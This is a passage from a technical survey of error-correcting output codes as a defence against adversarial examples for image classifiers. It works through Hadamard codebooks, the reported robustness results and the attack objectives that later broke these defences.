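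The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. If every pair differs in at least $d$ positions, the code can correct $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits. The 15-bit code has $d = 7$, so any three classifiers can be wrong without changing the label. One-hot codewords differ in only two positions, so a one-hot code can't correct any wrong bits. Dietterich and Bakiri, using decision trees, improved on the usual method in six of eight tasks. In learning to pronounce English letters, one of the six, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.3%.

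The method depends on errors in different bits being roughly independent. If two columns of the codebook split the classes in the same way, or in exactly opposite ways, their classifiers will tend to make the same mistakes. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore wanted the columns of a codebook to differ as well as the rows. In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) prove that when the noise in each bit is independent, the extra error it causes shrinks exponentially as the distance between codewords grows. They also prove that no codebook can remove noise that attaches to whole classes and so affects many bits together. Their theorems concern random noise, whereas an attacker can search for a perturbation that upsets many bits together.

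### Codes as a defence

In 2019 Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed using such codes against adversarial examples. Their codewords consist of 1s and −1s, and the network passes each logit through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k) = \frac{\max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\; 0)}{\sum_i \max(\tanh(z)\cdot C_i,\; 0)}$$

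where $z$ is the vector of logits and $C_k$ is the codeword of class $k$. The dot stands for a correlation: multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results.

The codewords are rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half of their positions. This is close to the largest possible distance for a code of a given length. Any two rows therefore have a correlation of zero, so a network whose output exactly matches one codeword gives that class a probability of 1.

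Here is a small Hadamard codebook for four classes, with + for 1 and − for −1.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Dog | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Ship | + | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| Truck | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

Suppose the network receives a picture of a cat and outputs

$$(0.9,\; -0.8,\; 0.7,\; -0.9,\; 0.6,\; 0.4,\; 0.8,\; -0.7)$$

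The sixth number has the wrong sign. The correlation with the cat codeword is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 5.0. The correlation is 1.2 for dog and −1.2 for both ship and truck, and the formula replaces the negative values with zero. This gives cat 5.0/6.2, or 81%, and dog 19%.

Dietterich and Bakiri had decoded by L1 distance instead, but for these codewords the two rules always choose the same class. When every output lies between −1 and 1, the L1 distance to a codeword is the number of bits minus the correlation, so here the distance is 3.0 to cat and 6.8 to dog.

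Suppose an attacker starts with a perfect cat output and flips bits towards dog. The two codewords differ in positions 2, 3, 6 and 7. Flipping the sixth bit leaves cat at 75%. Flipping the second as well produces a tie at 50%, and flipping the third makes the label dog, at 75%. Verma and Swami's 16-bit codewords differ in eight positions, so four complete flips give a tie and the fifth changes the label. The attacker can also change the label without complete flips, by moving all the differing outputs from their correct values to just past zero.

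### The case for the defence, and its results

Verma and Swami's first argument follows from this arithmetic. A large enough change to a single logit can change the label when the network uses one-hot targets and softmax, whereas a Hadamard code requires the attacker to change many outputs together.

Their second argument is that the code makes the classifier uncertain over a larger part of the space of possible logits. Softmax gives two classes similar probabilities only when their logits are nearly equal, which happens in a thin slice of that space. With the code in the example above, every set of eight large logits with the second and sixth signs flipped comes out at about 50% cat and 50% dog. An attacker who wants a confident mistake has to cross this region.

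One of Verma and Swami's illustrations is only half right. It uses two classes with one-hot codewords, the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, in place of tanh, and starting logits of (3, −3). If the attacker raises the second logit to 6, softmax gives the wrong class 95% and the new formula gives it 51%, as they intended. But if the attacker lowers the first logit to −6 instead, both methods give the wrong class 95%. A bigger limitation is that the argument is about confidence, while robust accuracy depends only on whether the label is correct. A cat image classified as a dog with 51% confidence is still misclassified. The uncertain region protects a system only if the system refuses to act on uncertain answers.

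Their third idea was to split the 16-bit code among four networks that share no weights, each producing four bits, so that a perturbation that fools one network would not necessarily fool the others. The members of an ordinary ensemble all learn the same task, but here, as *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) also stresses, each bit divides the classes differently.

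They tested the models in the white-box setting with standard attacks: PGD, C&W, and a "blind-spot" attack that rescales the image slightly before running C&W. These are the accuracies they reported in 2019 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Model | Clean | PGD | C&W | Blind-spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot with softmax, one network | 86.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
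| One-hot with logistic outputs, two networks | 87.7 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 88.8 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 64-bit code, four networks | 89.6 | 60.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 47.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

They also ran the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which was then at or near the top of public leaderboards, and measured 54.3% for the 64-bit ensemble. The ensemble had apparently beaten the best-known defence based on adversarial training without needing such training itself. The summary review from NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, called the results very promising. Within months, *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) disputed the defence's robustness.

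The table itself gave reasons for doubt. If the distance between codewords made the defence robust, the 16-bit code should have helped a single network, since it raises the distance from two to eight. Under PGD, it raised accuracy only from 7.0% to 9.9% on CIFAR-10, though on MNIST it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 42.1%. The large gain on CIFAR-10 appeared only when Verma and Swami combined the code with separate networks. This may be because the networks fail on different perturbations, or because the combination makes the gradients harder for PGD to use, and the table doesn't show which.

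The C&W results point towards the second explanation. C&W doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, and a large enough change can turn any image into any other, so success is trivial at large distances. Yet on MNIST the attack failed on every image, leaving the 16-bit ensemble with 100% accuracy.

Verma and Swami checked for gradient masking. They showed that PGD brings accuracy on MNIST close to zero once the budget passes 0.5, and took this as evidence of genuine robustness. This result shows that the gradients aren't useless, but they could still be poor enough for PGD to miss adversarial examples at the smaller budgets that matter.

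Their choice of rows may also have weakened the code. They used the first ten rows of the 16-bit matrix and left the columns for future work. If they used Sylvester's standard construction, one column has the same value for all ten classes, and the sixteen columns form eight pairs that differ only in the last two classes. For the other eight classes, the network would be predicting the same bit twice in each pair.

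### Other codebooks and how their designers attacked them

Later designers and one earlier pair got their codewords in other ways. Some also designed attacks on the codewords, and those attacks are more informative than the codebooks.

Saito and Roy (2018) gave each class a code a year before Verma and Swami did. In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, they used a secret key to generate a random codeword of 128 numbers between −1 and 1 for each class. They trained the network to minimise the mean-squared error between its tanh outputs and the correct codeword, and predicted the class whose codeword was nearest to the output. In their white-box tests, they gave the attacker the codewords and replaced cross-entropy with mean-squared error in the gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 0.1, the network kept 83.9% accuracy under PGD, compared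 with 4.1% for a conventional network.

Their own results show that this PGD attack was weak. They also ran the Basic Iterative Method, which is PGD without the random start. It used ten steps of 0.05, while PGD used forty steps of 0.01, and it reduced accuracy to 39.0% at the same budget.

They then tailored C&W to the defence. The original attack compares logits on the assumption that each class has one, which makes no sense for a network with 128 outputs and ten classes. Saito and Roy compared distances to codewords instead:

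$$f(x') = \max\Big(D(z(x'), c_t) - \min_{i \neq t} D(z(x'), c_i),\; 0\Big)$$

Here $D$ is Euclidean distance, $c_t$ is the codeword of the target class and the other $c_i$ are the remaining codewords. The targeted success rate rose from 36.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 71.5% on MNIST. Saito and Roy pointed out that the rate was higher still on conventional networks, at 100%. But this attack has no budget either, and giving more weight to success raised the MNIST figure again, to 77.2%, so the remaining failures are probably due more to the attack than to the network.

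In *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019) used random codewords at right angles to one another, each 2,000 numbers long. They mainly wanted to stop adversarial examples made on one network from working on another. They also argued that more outputs give the gradient more possible directions, so an attacker is less likely to pick a harmful one. That may hold for an attacker who works from a substitute network, but a white-box attacker can compute the harmful direction directly.

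Without adversarial training, using codewords of 2,000 numbers instead of 10 raised the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' model on MNIST from 18.1% to 54.9% under a white-box, single-step FGSM attack. The distance between codewords can't explain this gain, because vectors of equal length at right angles are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart in any number of dimensions.

Kim and colleagues used the codebook in their main white-box attack, which minimised the error to the nearest wrong codeword minus the error to the correct one, much like Saito and Roy's. On CIFAR-10 they combined the code with adversarial training and ran 5,000 steps of PGD from 50 random starts at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 52.4%, against 44.9% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. This is the most careful evaluation of the group, and it supports a much smaller claim. The 7.5-point gain may not all come from the code,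 because Kim and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, while the older network was trained only on adversarial ones.

An attack can also use the codebook indirectly. The decoder computes class scores from the codewords, so if it is differentiable, the gradients of an ordinary attack on the scores pass through the codebook. Gupta and Amin (2020), in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, attacked their defence this way, using 30 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. They had used an optimisation solver to choose 20 columns for ten classes, maximising the smallest distance between codewords, which was 10. With a separate network for each bit, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.3% on clean images and 16.5% under attack at a budget of 8/255. With the same codebook on the final layer of one network, accuracy under attack was 0.3%.

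Their MNIST results also count against the distance argument. At a budget of 0.3, a randomly generated codebook kept 16.3% accuracy even though its closest codewords were only 8 apart, while the optimised codebook kept 4.8%.

Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, did more to make the bits disagree. They chose a codebook with well-separated rows and columns, then jointly trained 30 binary classifiers with a loss term that encourages diversity. They ran PGD through the decoder with a margin loss, along with C&W, the blind-spot attack and JSMA, which changes only some of the pixels. PGD was the most effective, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 71.6% at a budget of 0.04.

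That figure is too high, as another table in the same paper shows. In that table, the same model had 59.6% accuracy after 200 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03. Every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.04, so robust accuracy at 0.04 can't be higher than 59.6%. Song and colleagues also retested Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble. On MNIST, its accuracy under PGD was 79.2%, compared with 92.9% in the original paper. On CIFAR-10, it was 63.1%, which is higher than the original 51.5% even though the retest used a larger budget. When two careful groups get results this different, the results aren't yet a reliable measure of the network's robustness.

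In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) have the network learn its codebook by contrastive learning, which trains it to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. They tested the defence only against FGSM and PGD, designed no attack on the codewords, and did not report the perturbation budget or the number of steps. One version kept 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and 3.2% under PGD. The version that did best under PGD kept 14.5%. Codes can also emerge without a codebook, in networks that gather each class's features into a cluster.

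The newest work uses the codes' redundancy to detect attacks. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) find the valid mixture of codewords that best fits each output and treat the remainder as a sign of tampering. The remainder is zero when the output equals any codeword, right or wrong, so their simplest detector would miss an attack that pushes an output all the way to a wrong codeword.

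### Far apart in the output, close together in the input

All these designs put the codewords far apart in output space. However, an attacker's budget limits how much the image can change, and a small change to the image can still move the output a long way.

Verma and Swami tried to connect the two. For a small change $\delta x$ to the image, the change in the logits satisfies

$$\|\delta z\| \le \|J\| \cdot \|\delta x\|$$

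where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the pixels. If a code forces the attacker to cause a larger $\delta z$, and $\|J\|$ stays about the same, then $\delta x$ has to be larger too. They wrote that they had observed comparable values of $\|J\|$ on several datasets, and the whole argument rests on this.

In general, there is little reason to expect that moving the codewords further apart will make a network more robust. If two training images lie a distance $r$ apart and the network maps them to outputs a distance $D$ apart, its slope must be at least $D/r$ somewhere between them. Moving the codewords further apart therefore requires a steeper network.

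A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose an "image" is a single number $x$, with cats above zero and dogs below, and the network has one output, $\tanh(kx)$. Suppose also that one cat is at $x = 0.02$.

- With $k = 5$, the logit is 0.1 and the output is 0.10, barely on the cat side.
- With $k = 500$, the logit is 10 and the output is 1.00, as good as the perfect codeword.

In both networks, changing the input by just over 0.02 changes the classification from cat to dog. The attacker has to move the second network's logit a hundred times as far, but the slope is also a hundred times as steep, so the greater distance in output space doesn't make the network safer.

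Adding bits doesn't help if they all switch at the same point. If the codewords for cat and dog differ in eight positions and all eight outputs switch at $x = 0$, the Hamming distance is 8, but the attacker still needs to move the image by only 0.02. If the outputs instead switch one at a time, after moves of 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.16, the label changes only at the fifth switch, so the attacker must move the image by 0.10, five times as far. The protection therefore depends on where each bit's boundary lies among the images, which the codebook doesn't determine.

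The slope of the steep network's output is also only about 0.000004 at $x = 0.02$, because tanh is almost flat there. This affects the evaluation, since an attack that follows this slope gets very little signal even though the boundary is right next to the image. The slope of the logit at the same point is 500.

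## Building an attack from the class codes

The simplest attack for someone who has the codebook is to take the defence objective, replace the correct codeword with a wrong class's codeword, and adjust the image to minimise the result. This needs care because the gradients can vanish and one natural version of the objective rewards outputs the attacker does not want.

### From the training loss to an L1 objective

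Let $h = \tanh(z)$ be the network's $N$ outputs, each between −1 and 1, and let $c$ be a codeword of 1s and −1s. Designers usually train such networks, according to *JMA*, by minimising the hinge loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(1 - c_i h_i,\; 0)$$

The product $c_i h_i$ is never larger than 1, so the zero never comes into play. What remains, $1 - c_i h_i$, is the distance between the output and the bit: $1 - h_i$ when the bit is 1, and $1 + h_i$ when it is −1. The hinge loss on these outputs is therefore the L1 distance under another name, and

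$$\|h - c\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i - c_i| = N - h \cdot c$$

The decoder picks the class whose codeword $c$ has the largest correlation $h \cdot c$. Since $N$ is fixed, an attacker who lowers the L1 distance to a codeword by one unit raises that class's correlation by one unit.

The attack is PGD with this distance as the loss. For a target class $t$ with codeword $c_t$, each step is

$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \|h(x^k) - c_t\|_1)\big)$$

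After each step, the attacker runs the real decoder and saves the image if the label is wrong. They then repeat the whole run for every other wrong class.

Squared L2 distance is the obvious alternative. Expanding it gives

$$\|h - c\|_2^2 = \|h\|_2^2 - 2\,h\cdot c + N$$

For a single output, $\|h\|_2^2$ is the same for every codeword, so both distances put the classes in the same order. But an attack compares different outputs with one codeword, so $\|h\|_2^2$ can change the ranking. Suppose the target codeword is six 1s. The output (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1) has a correlation of 2.0 with it, an L1 distance of 4.0 and a squared L2 distance of 8.0. If all six outputs are 0.3, the correlation is 1.8 and the L1 distance is 4.2, but the squared L2 distance is 2.94. An attacker using squared L2 would strongly prefer the second output, despite its lower correlation.

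The two objectives also weight the outputs differently. The L1 gradient has the same magnitude for every output, whereas the squared L2 gradient grows in proportion to an output's distance from its target. Squared L2 therefore helps when the attack is failing because a few bits are still far from their targets, but it wastes effort when the decoder would return the target class even with those bits wrong.

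The L1 identity holds only when the codewords consist of 1s and −1s and the outputs lie between −1 and 1. Chou and Chen, for example, set each codeword to the average output for its class and decode by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. An attacker should compare cosines against that defence, because the L1 distance doesn't match the decoder.

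### Why attacks work on the logits

To change an output, the attacker has to change the logit behind it. By the chain rule, the slope of the L1 distance with respect to logit $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\|h - c_t\|_1 = -c_{t,i}\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(z_i)\big)$$

The factor in brackets shrinks quickly as the network becomes more certain of a bit.

| Logit $z$ | Output $\tanh(z)$ | Factor $1 - \tanh^2(z)$ |
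|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.9993 | 0.0013 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.000025 |

PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so shrinking every bit's gradient by the same factor wouldn't affect the attack. But tanh shrinks them unequally. A bit with a logit of 0.5 has a factor of 0.79, nearly 600 times that of a bit with a logit of 4. If the target codeword requires the attacker to flip the second bit, that bit's gradient barely affects the sum, and the attack's steps go towards changing the first bit, which was already undecided. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 9, and a gradient computed from that rounded value is zero.

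Trained networks do show very small gradients. *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2022) plots how strongly two class scores respond to the weights of the last layer. The colour scale runs from −1 to 1 for a one-hot network and from −0.0004 to 0.0004 for a network with 16-bit codewords. These gradients are for weights rather than pixels, but gradients for pixels pass back through the same tanh.

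The usual remedy is to drop the tanh during the attack and maximise $z \cdot c_t$. The slope of this objective with respect to each logit is 1 or −1, however certain the network is.

### Consistent objectives

Tramèr and colleagues want attack objectives to be consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to an input that is closer to misclassification or further into it. If the objective is inconsistent, an attack can fail even when the gradient is steep and the optimiser finds the best possible value.

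Maximising the distance from the correct codeword is not a consistent objective, though an untargeted attacker might naturally try it. A small codebook in which every pair of codewords differs in four positions shows this.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| B | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| C | + | + | − | − | − | − |

Suppose the correct class is A and the attacker's budget allows either of these outputs:

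| Output | L1 distance to A | to B | to C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | A |
| (−0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 1, 1, 1) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 9.4 | B |

An attacker who maximises the distance from A chooses 4.5 over 4.2 and gets an image that the network still classifies correctly, although an adversarial example was available. More steps and restarts wouldn't help, because the optimiser has already maximised that distance.

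The problem comes from positions 5 and 6, where A and B agree. Lowering those outputs from 1 to 0.25 adds 1.5 to the distance from each codeword, so it doesn't help make B the nearer of the two. The effect can be much larger than in this example. The output (−0.9, −0.9, 1, 1, −0.9, −0.9) is 7.6 away from A, but A is still the nearest codeword because B and C are both 8.0 away.

Minimising the distance to a target codeword works better than maximising the distance from the original one, although a smaller distance to the target does not always mean the attack is closer to success. With B as the target, the output (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −1, 1, 1) is 4.2 from B and gets the label A, while (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) is 4.5 from B and gets the label B. But a targeted attack that keeps reducing the distance must eventually succeed. If all codewords differ in at least $d$ positions, any two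 are at least $2d$ apart in L1 distance, so an output less than $d$ from the target is more than $d$ from every other codeword. Here $d$ is 4. A perfect A output is 8 from B, so an attack starting there is certain to succeed once it has covered more than half that distance. Moving away from A guarantees an error only beyond a distance of 8, out of a possible 12.

The margin removes the inconsistency altogether. For a correct class $y$, it is

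$$M(h) = \max_{j \neq y} h\cdot c_j - h \cdot c_y$$

This is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher correlation than the correct one. In the example, it is −2.0 for the output that stays A and 0.4 for the output that becomes B. An attacker can also take the wrong classes one at a time and maximise $h \cdot (c_t - c_y)$ for each. The positions where the two codewords agree then cancel, so the bits that caused the problem above no longer affect the attack.

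The choice between L1 and squared L2 doesn't matter here either. Subtracting the squared L2 distance to $c_t$ from the squared L2 distance to $c_y$ cancels the $\|h\|_2^2$ term and leaves exactly twice the difference in L1 distances. Saito and Roy's tailored C&W attack already compared distances to codewords this way in 2018.

Consistency conflicts with the advice to work on logits. Suppose that the correct class is A, the target is B, and the logits in the four positions where they differ are (−20, 3, 3, 3). The attack objective sums them to −11, which suggests that the attacker has comfortably reached B, because the one large logit outweighs the other three. But the decoder first applies tanh, which turns the logits into about (−1, 1, 1, 1), so the three positive values outweigh the negative one and the label is still A.

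The attacker can avoid this by ignoring each bit once it is correct by a margin $\gamma$, using the objective $\sum_i \max(0,\, \gamma - c_{t,i} z_i)$, which *JMA* describes as an extension of C&W to networks with several labels. The attacker can also run the attack twice, with and without tanh, and keep the successes from both. In either case, the attacker must check success with the complete decoder, including tanh.

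### Where the L1 objective has been used

There appears to be no published robust accuracy for an L1 attack with class-specific codes on images, so the attack above remains a derivation. Özdenizci and Legenstein used the same objective in a different threat model, where the attacker alters the network's stored weights instead of the images. A physical fault in a memory chip can flip individual bits, and a few well-chosen flips can change what a network does. They proposed codewords as a defence, arguing that a flip that changes one class's score would also disturb the others.

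In their conference slides, Özdenizci and Legenstein call their attacks "well-informed about the defense" because the attacks use the L1 objective and the class-specific codes. In the main test, the attacker tries to make the network label every image of one class as another class without changing the labels of the remaining images. The objective, given in the supplement, adds the L1 distance between the outputs for the attacked class and the target codeword to the L1 distance between the outputs for other images and their correct codewords. The results are for CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights.

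| Network | Attack success (%) | Bit flips needed | Accuracy on other classes afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 99.1 | 27.9 | 84.4 |
| 16-bit code | 99.5 | 95.7 | 53.2 |
| 64-bit code | 99.6 | 281.8 | 46.4 |

The attack ran until it had succeeded on every image the attacker was using, so the success rates are high by design, and the number of flips needed is the measure of the defence. With the 64-bit code, the attack needed ten times as many flips, which made it much easier to notice. On ImageNet, the number of flips rose from 7.7 to 145.1.

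Özdenizci and Legenstein report that another attack, which changes only the last layer in order to misclassify a single image, never succeeded on their coded networks with the L1 objective. When they replaced that objective with binary cross-entropy, computed on each bit separately, the attack succeeded on 97.6% of images against the 16-bit code and 72.4% against the 64-bit code.

They don't explain the failure, but vanishing gradients are a likely cause. For a bit with a logit of 4 that the attacker wants to flip, the L1 distance has a slope of 0.0013, while binary cross-entropy has a slope of 0.98 because its logarithm cancels the flattening of the output function. If so, the flip counts in the table are probably too high, since the attack behind them also used L1. Rerunning it with binary cross-entropy would settle the matter.

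### Breaking the error-correcting ensemble

The best-documented case for attacks on images is Verma and Swami's ensemble, which Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020. They first became suspicious because of a plot that Verma and Swami had offered as evidence against gradient masking. It showed accuracy of nearly 40% at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image uniform grey. The attack used for the plot had therefore missed many adversarial examples.

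Tramèr and colleagues found the reason in the code. Each network's output went through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function much like tanh. The program then combined the outputs into class scores, took the logarithm of the scores and fed the result to softmax. An attack that uses cross-entropy takes another logarithm. Logarithms are extremely steep near zero, so this chain of operations is numerically very unstable.

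Apart from any rounding, Verma and Swami's published formula is flawed because it replaces negative correlations with zero before it computes probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a correlation of 5 and every other class has a negative correlation. The probability of the correct class is 5/5 = 1. If the attacker lowers its correlation to 4.9, the probability is 4.9/4.9, which is still 1. The gradient of cross-entropy is therefore exactly zero, so it doesn't show the attacker that lowering the correlation was progress.

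The new attack bypassed all this. Tramèr and colleagues removed the final sigmoid and the logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss from C&W. That alone brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 20% at an L∞ budget of 0.031, compared with the 57% originally reported. They then made the search more thorough:

- They targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn.
- They ran each targeted attack from five random starting points.
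- They accepted a success at any of the 100 steps, even if the last step was a failure.

Accuracy ended up under 5%. The full search takes up to 4,500 steps per image and lowered accuracy by a further 15 percentage points or so, while changing the objective had lowered it by nearly 40. An evaluator with limited computing time should correct the objective before adding restarts. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the three refinements, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

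### Pushing one bit at a time

Tramèr and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, also from 2020, Zhang, Tondi, Lv and Barni tried to reach a chosen class, which is harder. They first adapted C&W by replacing its logits with correlations, which gives the margin described above. But the correlations are computed after the tanh, so this version loses the main advantage of C&W, which is that it works on logits.

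They also noticed that an attack could change one output bit while hardly affecting the rest, since the defence trains the bits separately. Their own attack exploits this. For a target codeword $t$ of 1s and −1s, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2 - \lambda \cdot \min\Big(\min_i\, 2\,t_i\, z_i(x+\delta),\; \kappa\Big)$$

The product $t_i z_i$ is positive when a bit agrees with the target codeword and negative otherwise. The inner minimum selects the bit that disagrees most. If the products for four bits are 3, −2.5, −2 and 1.5, the attack raises the second product until it is no longer the smallest, then raises whichever product is now smallest. It stops raising the products once every $2t_iz_i$ is at least $\kappa$. As in C&W, a binary search sets the constant $\lambda$.

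With $\kappa = 0$, this objective is satisfied only when every bit matches, but the decoder can assign the target label without a perfect match. An output with one bit badly wrong and fifteen right would score worse than one with all sixteen slightly wrong, even though only the first gets the target label. The algorithm therefore checks the label the decoder actually assigns at every step and saves the smallest perturbation that produces the target label.

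Zhang and colleagues built their own versions of the defence, with one network branch per bit and the first six layers shared. They attacked 300 random test images for each of three tasks, each image with a random target class. The traffic-sign task, from the German dataset GTSRB, had 32 classes and 32-bit codewords, while the other two had ten classes and 16-bit codewords. The table gives the results at the strongest settings. The typical change per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255, is calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper.

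| Task | New attack: success (%) | Change | Adapted C&W: success (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6 | 3.1 | 92.6 | 3.6 |
| Traffic signs | 93.3 | 2.9 | 42.3 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | 72.3 | 19.5 | 57.6 | 24.5 |

On the traffic signs, hardly any attacks with the bit-by-bit objective failed, while more than half of the adapted C&W attacks did. Anyone who tried only adapted C&W would have wrongly concluded that longer codewords work. Success also depended on computing time. When limited to five rounds of binary search with 100 steps per round, the new attack succeeded on only 40.3% of the traffic signs, and adapted C&W on 7.0%.

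These success rates aren't comparable with robust accuracy at a fixed budget, because neither attack has a fixed limit on the size of its changes. A typical change of 3.1 levels on a CIFAR-10 image is an L2 distance of about 0.67, above the 0.5 that RobustBench allows. Some of the successes would therefore not count under RobustBench's limit, although an untargeted attack would have needed smaller changes.

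The distortion is a better measure of what the code contributes. On an ordinary one-hot network for CIFAR-10, C&W succeeded on every image with a typical change of 2.6 levels. With the code, the typical change rose to 3.1 levels, about a fifth larger. Zhang and colleagues also judged this gain to be real but small.

They also tried LOTS, an attack that pushes the logits towards the average logits of 50 images from the target class. LOTS doesn't use the codebook, so hiding the codebook doesn't protect against it. It did about as well as the bit-by-bit attack on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST, and took 80 seconds per image instead of 800. On the traffic signs it reached only 42%.

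Verma and Swami had argued that a code at least makes the network uncertain about its mistakes, so that a system could refuse to act on them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by raising $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$, the network gave the target class an average probability of 0.546 after the attack, compared with 0.908 for the correct class on clean images. At $\kappa = 5$, the average rose to 0.993, so a system that rejected uncertain answers would have accepted these adversarial examples more readily than clean images. The typical change also grew, from 3.0 to 4.3 levels. The success rate fell from 88.0% to 82.7%, partly because Zhang and colleagues counted attacks that missed the higher threshold as failures.

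Tramèr and colleagues left as an exercise whether it would help to reject every input whose bits don't all match a codeword. An attack that reaches a positive $\kappa$ has made every bit match the target codeword, so the same result implies that at least 82.7% of the images would have passed that check too. The attack would also be a natural test for the Hadamard-code detector of Görnhardt and colleagues.

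### Measuring distance by the effort it takes

All the objectives so far measure distance in the output space, but the attacker wants to keep changes to the image small. A short distance in the output space can require a large change to the image, because some outputs are much less sensitive to the image than others. *JMA* (Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance Attack) accounts for these differences in sensitivity.

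For a small perturbation $\delta$, the logits change by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. If the attacker wants the logits to move by $d$, the smallest perturbation that does it has squared length

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = d^{\mathsf T}(JJ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}d$$

The attacker then looks for the smallest $d$ that gives the target codeword the highest correlation of any codeword. Because the correlations are linear, this is a standard optimisation problem that a solver can handle quickly.

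Suppose a network has two logits, which respond to different pixels. One moves by 10 for each unit of change in the image and the other moves by 1. The attacker needs the two movements to add up to 2. An attacker who minimises the Euclidean distance between outputs would move the logits by (1, 1), which takes a perturbation of length 1.005. The smallest perturbation that works moves them by about (1.98, 0.02) and has length 0.199, about a fifth as long.

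If the network were exactly linear, a single step would be enough. In practice, the attack recomputes $J$ after each small step until the label changes, then searches back towards the original image for the smallest change that still changes the label.

*JMA* compares this attack with earlier attacks on 200 correctly classified images per task, each with a random target class. The table gives the success rate in per cent and, in brackets, the average number of seconds per image. For the earlier attacks, it shows results for the settings with the highest success rates.

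| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMA | 100 (3) | 98 (9) | 100 (46) |
| Bit-by-bit attack of Zhang and colleagues | 99 (2,173) | 93 (2,313) | 73 (2,755) |
| C&W on correlations | 99 (340) | 31 (1,454) | 52 (841) |
| C&W for several labels | 57 (1,409) | 78 (2,973) | 64 (1,680) |
| LOTS | 100 (9) | 40 (98) | 78 (600) |

On CIFAR-10, C&W on correlations did better in these 2024 tests than in 2020 and matched the bit-by-bit attack. The earlier six-point gap may therefore have come from the particular networks or images. The large gap on traffic signs appeared again. JMA's main advantage on CIFAR-10 is speed. It also changed the images less, by about 2.7 levels compared with 3.5 for the bit-by-bit attack and 4.1 for LOTS.

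JMA changes the earlier conclusions most on MNIST. In 2020, more than a quarter of the attacks on MNIST had failed, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that robustness might simply be easy to achieve on that dataset. JMA succeeded on all 200 images, with changes about as large as the bit-by-bit attack's, so most, if not all, of the earlier failures were due to weaknesses in the attack.

*JMA* leaves out PGD and AutoAttack on the grounds that they would need a suitable loss function to attack a coded network. The margin is such a function, and PGD with a margin loss had brought Verma and Swami's ensemble below 5% four years earlier. The comparison would be more useful if it included that attack and used a fixed budget.

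### Keeping the classifiers independent

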